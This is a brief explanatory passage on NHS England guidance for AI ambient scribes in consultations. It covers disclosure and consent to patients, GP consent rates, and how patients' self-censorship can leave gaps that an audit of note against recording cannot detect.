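Clinicians in England don't need explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care, but they must be open about using it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). Patients have a right to object, but they can only do so if they know the scribe is on. In a survey cited by *For the record*, only 59% of general practitioners routinely asked for consent.

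Telling patients that a scribe is listening can also affect what goes into the note. Some patients in the research on scribes said they would censor themselves if one was listening. If a patient doesn't mention her drinking for this reason, it will be missing from both the note and the recording, so an audit that compares the two won't detect the omission.
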